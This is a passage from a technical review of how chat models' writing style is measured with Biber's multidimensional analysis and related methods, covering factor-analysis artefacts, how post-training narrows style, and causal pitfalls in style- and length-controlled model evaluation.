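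The names can mislead in other ways. "If the smell remains, you should boil the kettle again to remove the residue" is only an instruction, but its conditional, modal of necessity and infinitive all raise the score for persuasion. In Biber's data, writing about hobbies scores higher on this dimension than public conversations do. An evaluator who reported that a model was "high on overt persuasion" could easily lead readers to think that it manipulates people, which the feature counts would not support.

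### Old dimensions or new ones

A researcher with a new set of chat answers can score them on Biber's dimensions or run a new factor analysis. In *Methodology*, a chapter from a book on the English used in textbooks, Le Foll (2024) calls the first approach additive multidimensional analysis and the second full multidimensional analysis.

Using the 1988 dimensions makes results comparable with decades of work on human registers, though full comparability also requires counts from Biber's own tagger, as Lancaster University notes in the guide to its online tool. The dimensions long predate chat models, so nobody can have chosen them to make a particular model look odd. One answer is enough to compute a score, so there is no need for a large new sample. The dimensions also seem fairly general, at least for texts by people. Argamon reports that studies of other corpora have found substantially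 the same factors, though their prominence depends on the mix of registers.

A new analysis can include headings, bold type, lists and stock offers of help, and can show whether they vary with grammatical features. It may also find dimensions that were not present in the 1988 texts. Argamon describes a study of blogs in which Grieve and colleagues recovered some of Biber's factors and found others, including one for how directly a post addresses its reader, which is a plausible dimension for chat too. However, the results depend on which prompts and models are in the collection. When the models change, the dimensions may change too, which would make scores from different years no longer comparable.

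For Czech, the stylistic benchmark scored the models on eight dimensions that Cvrček and colleagues had extracted from 137 features of human-written Czech. Dimensions found this way suit the language and do not depend on the models being tested. The equivalent for chat would be to extract dimensions from human-written answers to the same kinds of request.

The 1988 dimensions are the better choice for comparing models with people. A new factor analysis, if it passes some tests, is more useful for explaining votes, where every text is a chat answer and layout may matter as much as grammar.

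### When the factors are artefacts

A common rule of thumb, repeated in CMU TextStat, is to have at least five texts per feature, or 335 texts for the full set of 67. With fewer, chance correlations become a serious problem. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 texts. With that many texts, about a hundred of the 2,211 feature pairs would correlate at more than 0.20 in absolute value even if no two features were related. The number of models also matters, because a thousand answers from three models are evidence about only those three models.

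Short answers make real correlations between features look weaker. Suppose a feature's underlying rate varies between answers, with a mean of 10 per 1,000 words and a standard deviation of 8, and chance determines the exact count in each answer. Real differences then make up about 76% of the variance in the counts for 500-word answers ($16/(16+5)$), but only about 24% for 50-word answers ($0.16/(0.16+0.5)$), most of which don't contain the feature at all. If two such features truly correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.46 in the long answers and 0.15 in the short ones, which is below the threshold at which the software drops features.

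Short answers also distort scores. One "well" in a 50-word answer is a rate of 20 per 1,000 words. If discourse particles have a reference mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 (again invented figures), that one word adds 9.5 to the score, more than enough to cancel the −5.7 of the job-interview answer.

When texts vary in length, length itself can become a factor. In Clarke and Grieve's study of Twitter, which Argamon cites, one dimension mainly reflected tweet length, because longer tweets had room for more varied grammar. The same could happen with chat answers, and it would be particularly damaging in research on votes. If voters liked long answers, a dimension that really measured length would predict their votes, and the researcher might conclude that voters liked the grammatical features in that dimension.

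Topic can also produce a factor. Answers to history questions use more past tense and third-person pronouns, whichever model writes them. If one model received more of these questions, its style would look more narrative.

Dentella and colleagues analysed 200 texts, half by people and half by ChatGPT-3.5, divided equally between college essays and encyclopedia entries. They kept the 20 grammatical features that occurred at least five times per 1,000 words, which gave them ten texts per feature, twice what the rule of thumb requires. Their second factor had nominalisations (−0.88) and phrases joined by "and" (−0.68) at one end, and adverbs (0.59) and passives (0.54) at the other. Scores on this factor separated the model's texts from the human ones, and differed relatively little between essays and encyclopedia entries within either group. Dentella and colleagues note that earlier research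 does not regularly find this pattern.

A collection made up of two groups can generate such a factor by itself. Take two features that are unrelated within each group, but that both have averages $d$ standard deviations higher in the model's texts. With groups of equal size, the correlation in the combined collection is

$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

If $d$ is 2, the correlation is 0.5, even though knowing one feature of a ChatGPT text would not help you predict the other. Differences between registers contribute to Biber's factors in the same way, but his analysis is meant to find those differences, because a register is used in a situation that can explain its grammar. Being written by ChatGPT-3.5 is not a communicative situation, so although the factor is still useful for identifying the model, it doesn't show that nominalisations and "and" phrases serve a common purpose.

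Dentella and colleagues go much further in interpreting their results, suggesting that the model's preference for nouns over verbs may come from a lack of communicative needs, and that the more complex parts of grammar may reflect a way of thinking unique to humans. Their data come from one 2023 model and two kinds of text. Post-training could also have produced the preference for nouns, and because they tested no base model, they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

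### Tests for a new dimension

The basic check is to split the collection in half, extract factors from each half and see whether they match. The split should go by prompt, so that answers to one question don't end up on both sides. A standard measure of agreement is the congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings $\lambda_j$ from one half with the loadings $\lambda'_j$ from the other:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \; \sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

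Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 when the two loading patterns are identical up to scale, and researchers usually treat values above about 0.95 as the same factor. Factors produced by chance correlations tend to fall below this threshold, but a factor that reflects model identity will easily exceed it because both halves of the data contain the same models.

To detect those, one can leave out a model, extract the factors from the others, and check whether the same features still vary together in the omitted model's answers. Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble one another even when they differ greatly in size, so it is better to leave out a whole family. A dimension that disappears without Gemma, for example, probably reflected Gemma's own style. Another test is to subtract each model's average from its counts before computing the correlations. Any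 dimension that remains must also vary between answers from the same model.

Correlating factor scores with word count will expose a length factor. Repeating the analysis on answers cut to equal length is a stronger test. Giving every model the same prompts prevents differences in topic between models, and subtracting the average for each prompt removes topic from the correlations. To check a factor's name, a second analyst could read texts from both ends of the factor, without seeing the feature list, and describe how they differ. If the description doesn't resemble the name, the name is probably an overinterpretation of the factor.

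### Alternatives to factor analysis

Factor analysis ignores who wrote each text until the dimensions are complete. Linear discriminant analysis uses the labels from the start. It looks for the weighted sum of features that best separates known groups, by choosing weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{w^{\top} B\, w}{w^{\top} W\, w}$$

where $B$ describes the variation between the groups and $W$ the variation within them. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, applied it to 66 of Biber's features, leaving out the type-token ratio because it depends on length. They wanted to distinguish student reports from before ChatGPT, articles by professional statisticians and academic prose by four models. They trained on three quarters of the texts and classified 99.46% of the remainder correctly.

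The result is still impressive, although always guessing "model" would have scored about 84%, the share of texts that came from the models. But part of the separation must come from the assignments, because the students were reporting on data sets for a course while the models were continuing published articles from many fields. The weights must also be interpreted more carefully than loadings, because each one depends on all the other features in the sum. Contractions are typical of the student reports, yet their weight is only −0.05, compared with −1.03 for first-person pronouns. When two features carry similar information, one may get most of the weight.

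Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Do all roads lead to Rome?*, point out that there is no statistical reason for the two methods to agree. They expected agreement for web registers because they thought communicative functions explain both how features group together and how registers differ. That argument doesn't apply to the differences between chat models, which may come from a company's choice of training data and serve no function for the reader. There may also be no single direction that separates models from people. Nieth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all five of their registers together, and it was right 88% of the time, while a separate classifier for each register was right between 92% and 99% of the time.

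The two approaches can also work together. Evert, Frenken and colleagues (2024) combine discriminant analysis with principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but summarises all the variation in the features rather than modelling only the variation they share.

Style embeddings don't depend on a list of features, so they can pick up patterns that nobody thought to count. A neural network turns each text into a long row of numbers and is trained so that texts in a similar style, often texts by the same author, end up close together. However, the individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person can read, and they can also reflect topic because authors return to the same subjects. According to Nieth and colleagues, MAUVE, a measure of the distance between two collections of text, agrees closely with human judgements but relies on embeddings that nobody can interpret.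 *Neurobiber* mentions a system called LISA that captures broad stylistic trends while giving some insight into what shapes its representations.

Features can also come from the preference data. One method asks a language model to describe, in plain words, how the answers in many pairs differ, such as "more formal" or "gives more examples", and then has a model score every pair on each difference. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and keeps the features that predict which answer people chose. Both methods can find tone, flattery and layout, which Biber's grammatical features miss, but they can also find differences of substance, such as "more accurate" or "covers more of the question". Because the researcher selects these features for their ability to predict votes, they will seem more predictive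 on those votes than they really are, so any claim about what voters prefer needs to be tested on a separate set of votes.

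## Where chat-tuned models fall on the dimensions

Chat models generally write more informational prose than people do in the same situation, and they refer to things more explicitly. The gap varies widely between registers, and post-training probably accounts for most of it. However, in most studies that place models on Biber's dimensions, the models continued or imitated human texts, so claims about ordinary chat answers need separate evidence.

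### Sentence structure in GPT-4o and Llama 3

In the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected, GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used nominalisations at 2.1 times the human rate and phrases joined by "and" at 1.9 times. Ratios can exaggerate the importance of a rare feature, but these gaps were also large relative to their variation from text to text, averaging 1.38 standard deviations for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalisations. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, GPT-4o would have the higher rate in about nine texts out of ten.

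The base versions of Llama 3 stayed closer to human rates, and their texts were also harder to tell from human writing. A classifier that adds up weighted features was about 75% accurate on these texts, compared with roughly 93–98% for the chat models. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, did better than this classifier on the base models. Base-model writing therefore also differs from human writing, but less in how often each feature occurs. Meta released only the start and end points of Llama 3's post-training, so this comparison covers the whole process, although Reinhart and colleagues call it instruction tuning.

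The classifiers worked on both of the study's corpora but did much worse on research abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from titles. Classifiers trained on text from chat models still beat chance on these abstracts, but those trained on text from base models did not. Some of the differences must be specific to particular models or registers.

### Positions on Biber's dimensions

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared 16 models, many of them under several settings. Its researchers combined each model's normalised gaps from human writing on the six dimensions, $b_1$ to $b_6$, into one score:

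$$B = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_6^2}$$

A model that scores 20 on one dimension and zero on the others gets the same $B$ as a model that scores about 8 on all six. The combined score is fine for a rough ranking, but it doesn't show whether a model has one strong tendency or drifts slightly on every dimension.

Most models were more informational than the human texts (dimension 1), more explicit in what they referred to (dimension 3), and less abstract (dimension 5). The shift on dimension 3 was the most consistent and often very large. This agrees with the feature counts, because nominalisations and phrases joined by "and" both raise a text's score for explicit reference.

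Biber's fifth dimension, labeled "abstract," depends largely on passives, and Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used passives without a named agent at about half the human rate. The shift on this dimension is therefore compatible with the common complaint that chat models write abstractly, because a model can often use phrases like "the implementation of the policy" and still score as non-abstract.

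Scores on the second and sixth dimensions hardly moved, which the benchmark's researchers take as a sign that narrative style and on-line elaboration are easy to imitate. That may overstate how well models imitate narrative style. Both the past tense and participial clauses raise the narrative score, and Nieth and colleagues found that models almost always used the past tense less and participial clauses more than people did. These differences partly cancel in an unweighted sum, so a model can match people's score while building its sentences quite differently.

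The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall, with a shift about as large as the change between the two halves of a human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well on the third dimension, where most other models failed.

No model did as well in Czech, where the best score was close to 40, about the same as the worst scores in English. Part of that gap comes from the measure. The Czech analysis uses 676 texts rather than 500 and eight dimensions rather than six. Each of these differences raises $B$ by about 15% even if the typical shift is the same, so a Czech score of 40 is comparable to an English score of about 30. The models are probably worse at Czech style, but by less than the difference in raw scores.

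A system prompt can affect style as much as the choice of model does. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's stylistic profile was closer to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own profile with the researchers' short prompt. The shift was large and fairly uniform across genres. The long prompt didn't include a request to continue the text, so the researchers added one after each passage, and the request's new position may explain some of the effect. Temperature had no systematic effect on the dimensions.

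### Differences between registers

Averages can match when the spread of the texts does not. The maximum mean discrepancy, with which Nieth and colleagues also set their human baseline, is sensitive to both. It treats each text as a point whose coordinates are its 67 standardised feature rates, and defines the similarity of two texts $x$ and $y$ as

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

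This is 1 for identical rates and approaches 0 as the texts move apart. The scale $\sigma$ is the median distance between texts. If $x$ and $x'$ are human texts, $y$ and $y'$ are model texts, and a bar means the average over all pairs, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

Suppose there is only one feature and $\sigma = 1$. Half of the human texts score −1 and half score +1, while every model text scores 0. The two averages are equal, so the benchmark's measure would give zero. The average similarity is 0.568 among the human texts, 1 among the model texts and 0.607 between the two sets, so the discrepancy is $0.568 + 1 - 2 \times 0.607 \approx 0.35$. It is above zero because the model texts all score the human average instead of varying as the human texts do.

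In every register, all seven models were further from the human texts than two human samples would normally be from each other. The Qwen 3 models were closest in conversation, stories and news, and the fully open Apertus 70B was closest in academic introductions and wikiHow articles. Larger models were not necessarily closer, as the Qwen models were among the smaller ones. Adding human examples to the prompt usually brought models only a little closer to the human texts, although it brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer in stories and news.

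Conversation seemed to be the hardest register for the models, and all seven were less involved than people on Biber's first dimension. The comparison between registers is less secure than the rankings within a register, because the researchers standardised the features and set $\sigma$ separately for each register.

The models used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, stories and wikiHow articles, but less often in academic introductions, where people use a great many. This looks more like convergence on a middle rate than a general tendency towards dense prose. In four of the five registers (all but conversation), the models' features also varied less from text to text than people's did. Zanotto and Aroyehun, in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, also found more variation in human writing, across eleven models and eight domains.

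Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a study with Shimazumi that compared 500 human-written sample texts from English textbooks, such as essays, reports and letters, with 500 counterparts by ChatGPT-3.5. They extracted dimensions from the human texts alone. The first runs from personal opinion and engagement, marked by stance adverbs, contractions and "you", to technical information, marked by nominalisations and long words. ChatGPT's texts were more impersonal in nearly every register. The mismatch with the register is easiest to see in an "informal letter" that opens with the statement that zoos have always sparked a controversial debate among conservationists.

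The prompts may have contributed to this. ChatGPT wrote a task description from the human text and later responded to that description. The zoo letter contains the phrase "According to the author", which belongs in a summary, so the description may not have made it clear that the task was to write a letter to a friend. Berber Sardinha's earlier comparison (2024) gave the model only a generic prompt for each register, which Nieth and colleagues consider too little context.

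Berber Sardinha blames a "register deficit". He argues that models cannot connect language to situations because they learn from enormous collections of text without register labels. But base models learn from the same kind of unlabelled text, and when given 500 words of a register, they continue it better than chat models do. Missing labels may make it harder for models to infer a register from a description, but they can't explain why models get worse at continuing one after post-training.

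Later work finds the same unevenness within academic writing. According to *Register alignment of ChatGPT generated academic texts* (2026), ChatGPT largely reproduced the register of journal articles but not that of textbooks, especially in biology. Newer models aren't always closer to people. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared models playing patients in medical interviews with people trained for the same role. The people averaged 12.9 words per turn, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came within about a word of that. Two later models averaged more, with 36.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All the models used fewer interjections and fillers than people.

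Another way to study model writing is to include it in the factor analysis. Berber Sardinha describes a study with Delfino that did this with 2,000 song lyrics by people and 2,000 by four models, using words rather than grammatical features. The models' lyrics turned the conflicts depicted in rap into general stories of virtue and empowerment. This finding concerns content at least as much as style. Combining equal amounts of human and model writing can also create factors by itself, as it may have done in Dentella and colleagues' study.

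### What post-training changes

To find out which stage of post-training changes style, researchers need the intermediate versions of a model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used four versions of the open model OLMo 32B: the base model, and the versions after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each continued short stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website. The researchers measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content, not with Biber's features. They also measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human stories tend to dwell on one thing and then jump. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

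| Version | Distance from human style (MMD²) | Variance in style between stories (human = 1) | Unevenness of topic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | – | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 | 0.096 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| After preference tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.081 |

The base model was closest to people overall because its style varied six times as much as theirs, and this wide range happened to overlap with human writing. Its individual continuations were not necessarily good imitations. In the earlier results, too, a base model may match human averages while its individual texts vary widely.

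Variance fell most at instruction tuning, but the prompt changed at the same step. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. The effect of preference tuning is clearer because the prompt stayed the same. Preference tuning moved the style further from human writing and cut the variance by about 40%. The model's five continuations of the same opening also became more alike. Their variance was 83% of the base model's after instruction tuning and about 40% after the two later stages. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had almost no further effect.

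The final model continued stories in nearly the same style whichever of the three human collections they came from. The largest style distance between any two collections was 0.61, while the largest between the model's continuations of them was 0.01.

The results for emotional tone are more ambiguous. About 20% of the sentences in the human *New Yorker* continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Post-training took the model from showing more emotion than the human writing to showing less. Li and colleagues describe this as an over-correction that left the model further from people than it started, but in their figures the final model was closer on conflict (12.5 points away instead of 27) and on surprise and curiosity (8 instead of 12), and about equally far away on neutral sentences.

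*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that post-training is not the cause of the "AI voice". It bases this on a comparison of four base models with their chat versions on 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". Each model wrote 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts on topics like remote work and climate change. Mahapatra divided the rate of each feature by its rate in a large collection of mostly human text, then averaged the ratios. The averages did not differ significantly between any base model and its chat version.

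| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The thirteenfold increase may have failed to reach significance because one feature dominated the average. The chat version of OLMo used headings at about 2,097 times the reference rate, which accounts for about five sixths of its average if that average covers all 24 features. If one feature out of $n$ rises by a huge amount $M$ while the others stay the same, the average rises by $M/n$. The standard deviation of the $n$ values is about $M/\sqrt{n}$, so the standard error of the average is also about $M/n$. The ratio of the increase to its standard error is then about 1 however large $M$ is, which is too small to be significant. A test on the logarithms of the ratios,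 or on individual answers, could have given a very different result. The Mistral comparison is also inexact, because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the chat model.

The choice of prompts also affects style. Mahapatra argues that essay questions bring out formal, structured prose because such prose usually follows them in the training data. This is plausible, and a person answering the same questions would also write "in conclusion" more often than it appears on the internet as a whole. When the prompt already calls for informational writing, post-training changes the style less. The stylistic benchmark offers some support. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode and the chat version, the first two dimensions shifted mostly in fiction, while news and academic texts changed little. However, the completion version had also had some training on human feedback, so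 it was not a true base model.

The two results are compatible because post-training can narrow a model's style and move it away from human fiction even if a test with little statistical power finds no change in the average of 24 ratios on essay questions. Mahapatra has good evidence that the prompt contributes to the "AI voice", but not good evidence that post-training has no effect on it.

The stage with the largest effect probably depends on the training recipe. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point, in two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7B model, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. In the 13B model, preference tuning had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. Branching factor measures predictability rather than style, but the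 reversal is a good reason not to generalise from the stages of a single model.

### One AI style or several

Chat models share a shift towards participial clauses, nominalisations and explicit reference, but they differ in more than the size of that shift. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used fewer clauses joined by "and" and more downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", than people did, while every version of Llama 3 did the reverse. Those versions include the base models, so some differences between families must already exist before post-training.

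The evidence on whether related models write alike is mixed. Nieth and colleagues found that they do, with the Gemma models far from all the others. Reinhart and colleagues trained a random forest to identify which of seven sources a text came from. It was right 66% of the time, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. But in the stylistic benchmark, models from the same company usually did not cluster together. One likely reason is that the first two studies mostly compared models of the same generation, while the benchmark's OpenAI models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. The benchmark also reduced each model to six averages, which discards much of what makes a model recognisable.

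The complete texts contain more clues. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current models to identify the developer behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from any of the other eight developers. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be because some developers train their models on the outputs of others, which could spread a style between companies. Some of the clues are matters of substance, such as the invented quotations that the detectors associated with Gemini.

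For ordinary chat, the most detailed comparison is by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They gave 18 models from 2024 to 2026 the same open-ended user requests, after removing instructions about style and format, and kept 279 requests with at least 30 usable answers from each model. For each property they measured the average distance between two answers from the same model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), two answers from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and two answers drawn at random from all requests and models ($D_{\text{random}}$). They then calculated

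$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$N$ is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers do.

| Property | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Function words | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.704 |
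| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models were fairly similar in grammar but very different in length, headings, and how they began and ended an answer. The similarity in grammar may not be specific to models, since people answering the same request might also use similar proportions of nouns and verbs. There were no human answers to compare. The differences in layout are easier to interpret, and readers notice them. When people rated how alike 90 pairs of answers were in form, their ratings correlated most strongly with whether the answers matched in their use of lists (0.59).

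These differences matter for studying votes because a voter compares two models with each other, not with a person. Participial clauses may be the clearest sign of machine writing but have little effect on the vote if both answers are full of them. Length and headings vary much more between competing answers, so they can affect the vote more.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families across three years of releases. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models repeat themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them, so the models became easier to tell apart on most of these measures.

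A model's chat style can vary with the product around it. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) analysed 33,000 answers from GPT with and without web search and from Google's AI overviews. GPT's answers averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it. The answers without search had a more varied vocabulary, but formality and sentence complexity were similar. A stylistic profile of a model is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the version, system prompt and tools.

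## Deciding what counts as style and what as substance

Chat models differ so much in the length and layout of their responses that adjusting for these features could make comparisons fairer, but an evaluator first has to decide which advantages to take out of the score. A numbered list can win a vote because it looks organised or because it helped the reader follow the steps, and an evaluator can't tell which from the number of list items.

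### What a feature does to a verdict

Causal diagrams make the possibilities easier to compare. An arrow means that changing the thing on its left would change the thing on its right. Suppose a model puts random words in bold, and graders like the look of it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{model} &\to \text{accuracy} \to \text{verdict}\\
\text{model} &\to \text{random bold type} \to \text{verdict}
\end{aligned}$$

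The bold type changes the verdict without improving the answer. If the same model also writes more accurate answers, anyone who compares accuracy with verdicts will attribute some of the bold type's effect to accuracy. The model is then a confounder, a common cause that distorts the comparison, because it affects accuracy directly and the verdict through its bold type. Adjusting for bold type blocks the second route. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that the prompt can also be a confounder, since a model that receives easier requests will look better than it is.

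Numbered steps in a repair guide work differently:

$$\text{model} \to \text{numbered steps} \to \text{reader can follow the repair} \to \text{verdict}$$

The steps are a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect, which here is a better answer. There is decent evidence that layout can help in this way. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and visual pointers improved, on average, what people remembered and could apply. Although those studies used teaching materials and nobody in them chose between two answers, they make it hard to dismiss layout as decoration.

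A feature can also be part of the substance. "This mole is harmless" and "this mole is probably harmless, but a photo can't rule out melanoma" are different claims:

$$\text{weak evidence} \to \text{“probably”} \to \text{verdict}$$

When the evidence is weak, only a hedged claim is honest, but a reward model that penalises hedges as a matter of style will favour the unhedged version. Other hedges are filler, as in "it may perhaps be worth noting that Paris is the capital of France". Counting "may" and "perhaps" doesn't distinguish filler from hedges that express real uncertainty.

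Even a change aimed only at length can alter substance. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the effect of shorter training answers from that of a broader change in style. The researchers cut 519 training answers to match the lengths of a restyled set. The share of answers with hedges fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with clarifying questions fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. Because the shorter answers were also more confident and less likely to include clarifying questions, the researchers could not attribute what the model learned from them to length alone.

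Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a formal way to draw the line. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer, $x$ the prompt and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ the features that the researcher has measured. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once you know the others, it gives you no further information about quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \text{all the features except } \phi_i]$$

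A feature is spurious if it has no effect on an answer's quality once the other listed features are accounted for. Otherwise it is structurally relevant. This test works well for random bold type. Numbered steps are harder to classify because the result depends on which other features are on the list. If the others are length and headings, the steps are relevant. If someone adds a measure of how easy the answer is to follow, the steps become spurious, because they improve the answer only by making it easier to follow. Lamparth and colleagues accept that preference data alone cannot fully settle the causal question, and that length in particular can affect quality in several ways.

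### How adjustment removes real quality

Suppose two models explain bicycle repairs, and we measure quality by the share of readers who complete the repair. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Success with numbered steps | Success without them | Answers that have steps | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 54% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 20% | 54% |

Model A leads by 16 points overall. Adjusting for steps means comparing the models separately on answers with steps and on answers without them. Model A leads by 4 points in both comparisons. The adjustment removes the other 12 points, which arise because Model A uses steps 60 percentage points more often and steps raise the success rate by 20 points. Those 12 points represent readers who fixed their bicycles. Removing them is over-adjustment, which means increasing bias through an adjustment meant to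 reduce it.

Now suppose the percentages are the shares of graders who approve of an answer, and the steps impress graders without helping anyone. The arithmetic is the same, but 4 points is now the fairer estimate of how much better Model A is. You can't tell from the table which situation you are in. Zilinskas and colleagues have the same problem with their French votes, which fit either explanation.

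*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that over-adjustment can enlarge or reverse differences, although many researchers assume it only shrinks them. In the paper's simulation, better-educated women have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raises the difference to 13 points, because education reduces smoking and the adjustment removes that benefit from the comparison. In the bicycle example, the difference can reverse. If Model A uses steps in only 20% of its answers and Model B in 80%, then 58% of Model A's readers succeed, compared with 66% of Model B's. The adjusted comparison still puts Model A ahead by 4 points, so a leaderboard based on it would rank Model A higher even though its readers fail more often.

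### Choosing the quantity

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises researchers generally not to control for anything that comes after the treatment. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, likewise recommends controlling for confounders but not for mediators. An answer's style always comes after the choice of model, so on a strict reading these rules forbid style control. But the rules concern total effects, and Smit and colleagues stress that whether a control counts as over-adjustment depends on the quantity being estimated.

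Let $Y(m, s)$ be the average score that model $m$'s answers would get if they were written in style $s$, and let $S_m$ be the mixture of styles that the model uses when left alone. An evaluator might want any of these:

| Quantity | Definition | In the bicycle example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | $Y(a, S_a) - Y(b, S_b)$ | 16 points |
| Preference at equal style | $Y(a, s) - Y(b, s)$ | 4 points |
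| Effect of changing style alone | $Y(a, s') - Y(a, s)$ | 20 points for adding steps |

A company that will deploy a model unmodified should care about the overall score, because its customers will get the model's style along with its content. A researcher who suspects that a new version has improved only in layout needs the comparison at equal style. Someone testing a judge for bias needs the effect of style alone, which is best measured by rewriting answers. None of these figures necessarily measures quality. If the scores come from votes, the comparison at equal style still measures only what voters prefer, and they may have preferred an answer because it flattered them.

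*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is unusually clear about its choice. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's, and it describes length as an "undesirable" mediator. That target is coherent, but "undesirable" is a value judgement that no regression can establish. "Equal length" also does not specify which length. A model with little to add might keep up with its rival at 50 words and fall well behind at 500.

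A regression that controls for length can give the wrong answer even when a comparison at equal length is what someone wants. Imagine a wordy model that spends 100 words on each point and a terse one that spends 50. Both make between three and six points, depending on how much they have to say. When both answers are 300 words long, the wordy model has made three points and the terse one six. The terse model therefore looks far better at equal length, although the two make the same number of points on average. Length is a collider, a common effect of two causes (wordiness and having more to say), and holding a collider fixed creates a misleading link between its causes.

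Dubois and colleagues anticipated a deliberate version of this problem, in which a developer could cut short the answers on which a model was doing badly so that the correction would attribute the bad results to length. They weakly penalized the size of the length term, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

Bradley–Terry ratings are measured in log-odds, so adjusting for style can also change the gaps between them when style favours neither model. Smit and colleagues note that adjusting for a variable can change an odds ratio even when the variable is not a confounder, mediator or collider. Suppose that Model A's rating is 1 higher than Model B's, and that a coin toss decides which answer gets formatting worth 2 rating units to voters. Model A wins 95% of the votes when it has the formatting, 27% when Model B has it, and 61% overall. A rating model that ignores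 formatting estimates the gap as $\ln(0.61/0.39) \approx 0.45$, while one that includes it recovers the gap of 1. A change in the order of the models is therefore better evidence that style mattered to the ranking than a change in the size of the gaps.

### Whether style and content can be separated

Preference at equal style makes sense only if one could change an answer's style without changing its substance. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, author of "The Status of Style" (1975), rejected the usual contrast between style and content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), he counted an author's choice to write about social issues rather than battles as part of the author's style. On this view, stylistic features are those characteristic of an author, period, place or school, so they work like a signature.

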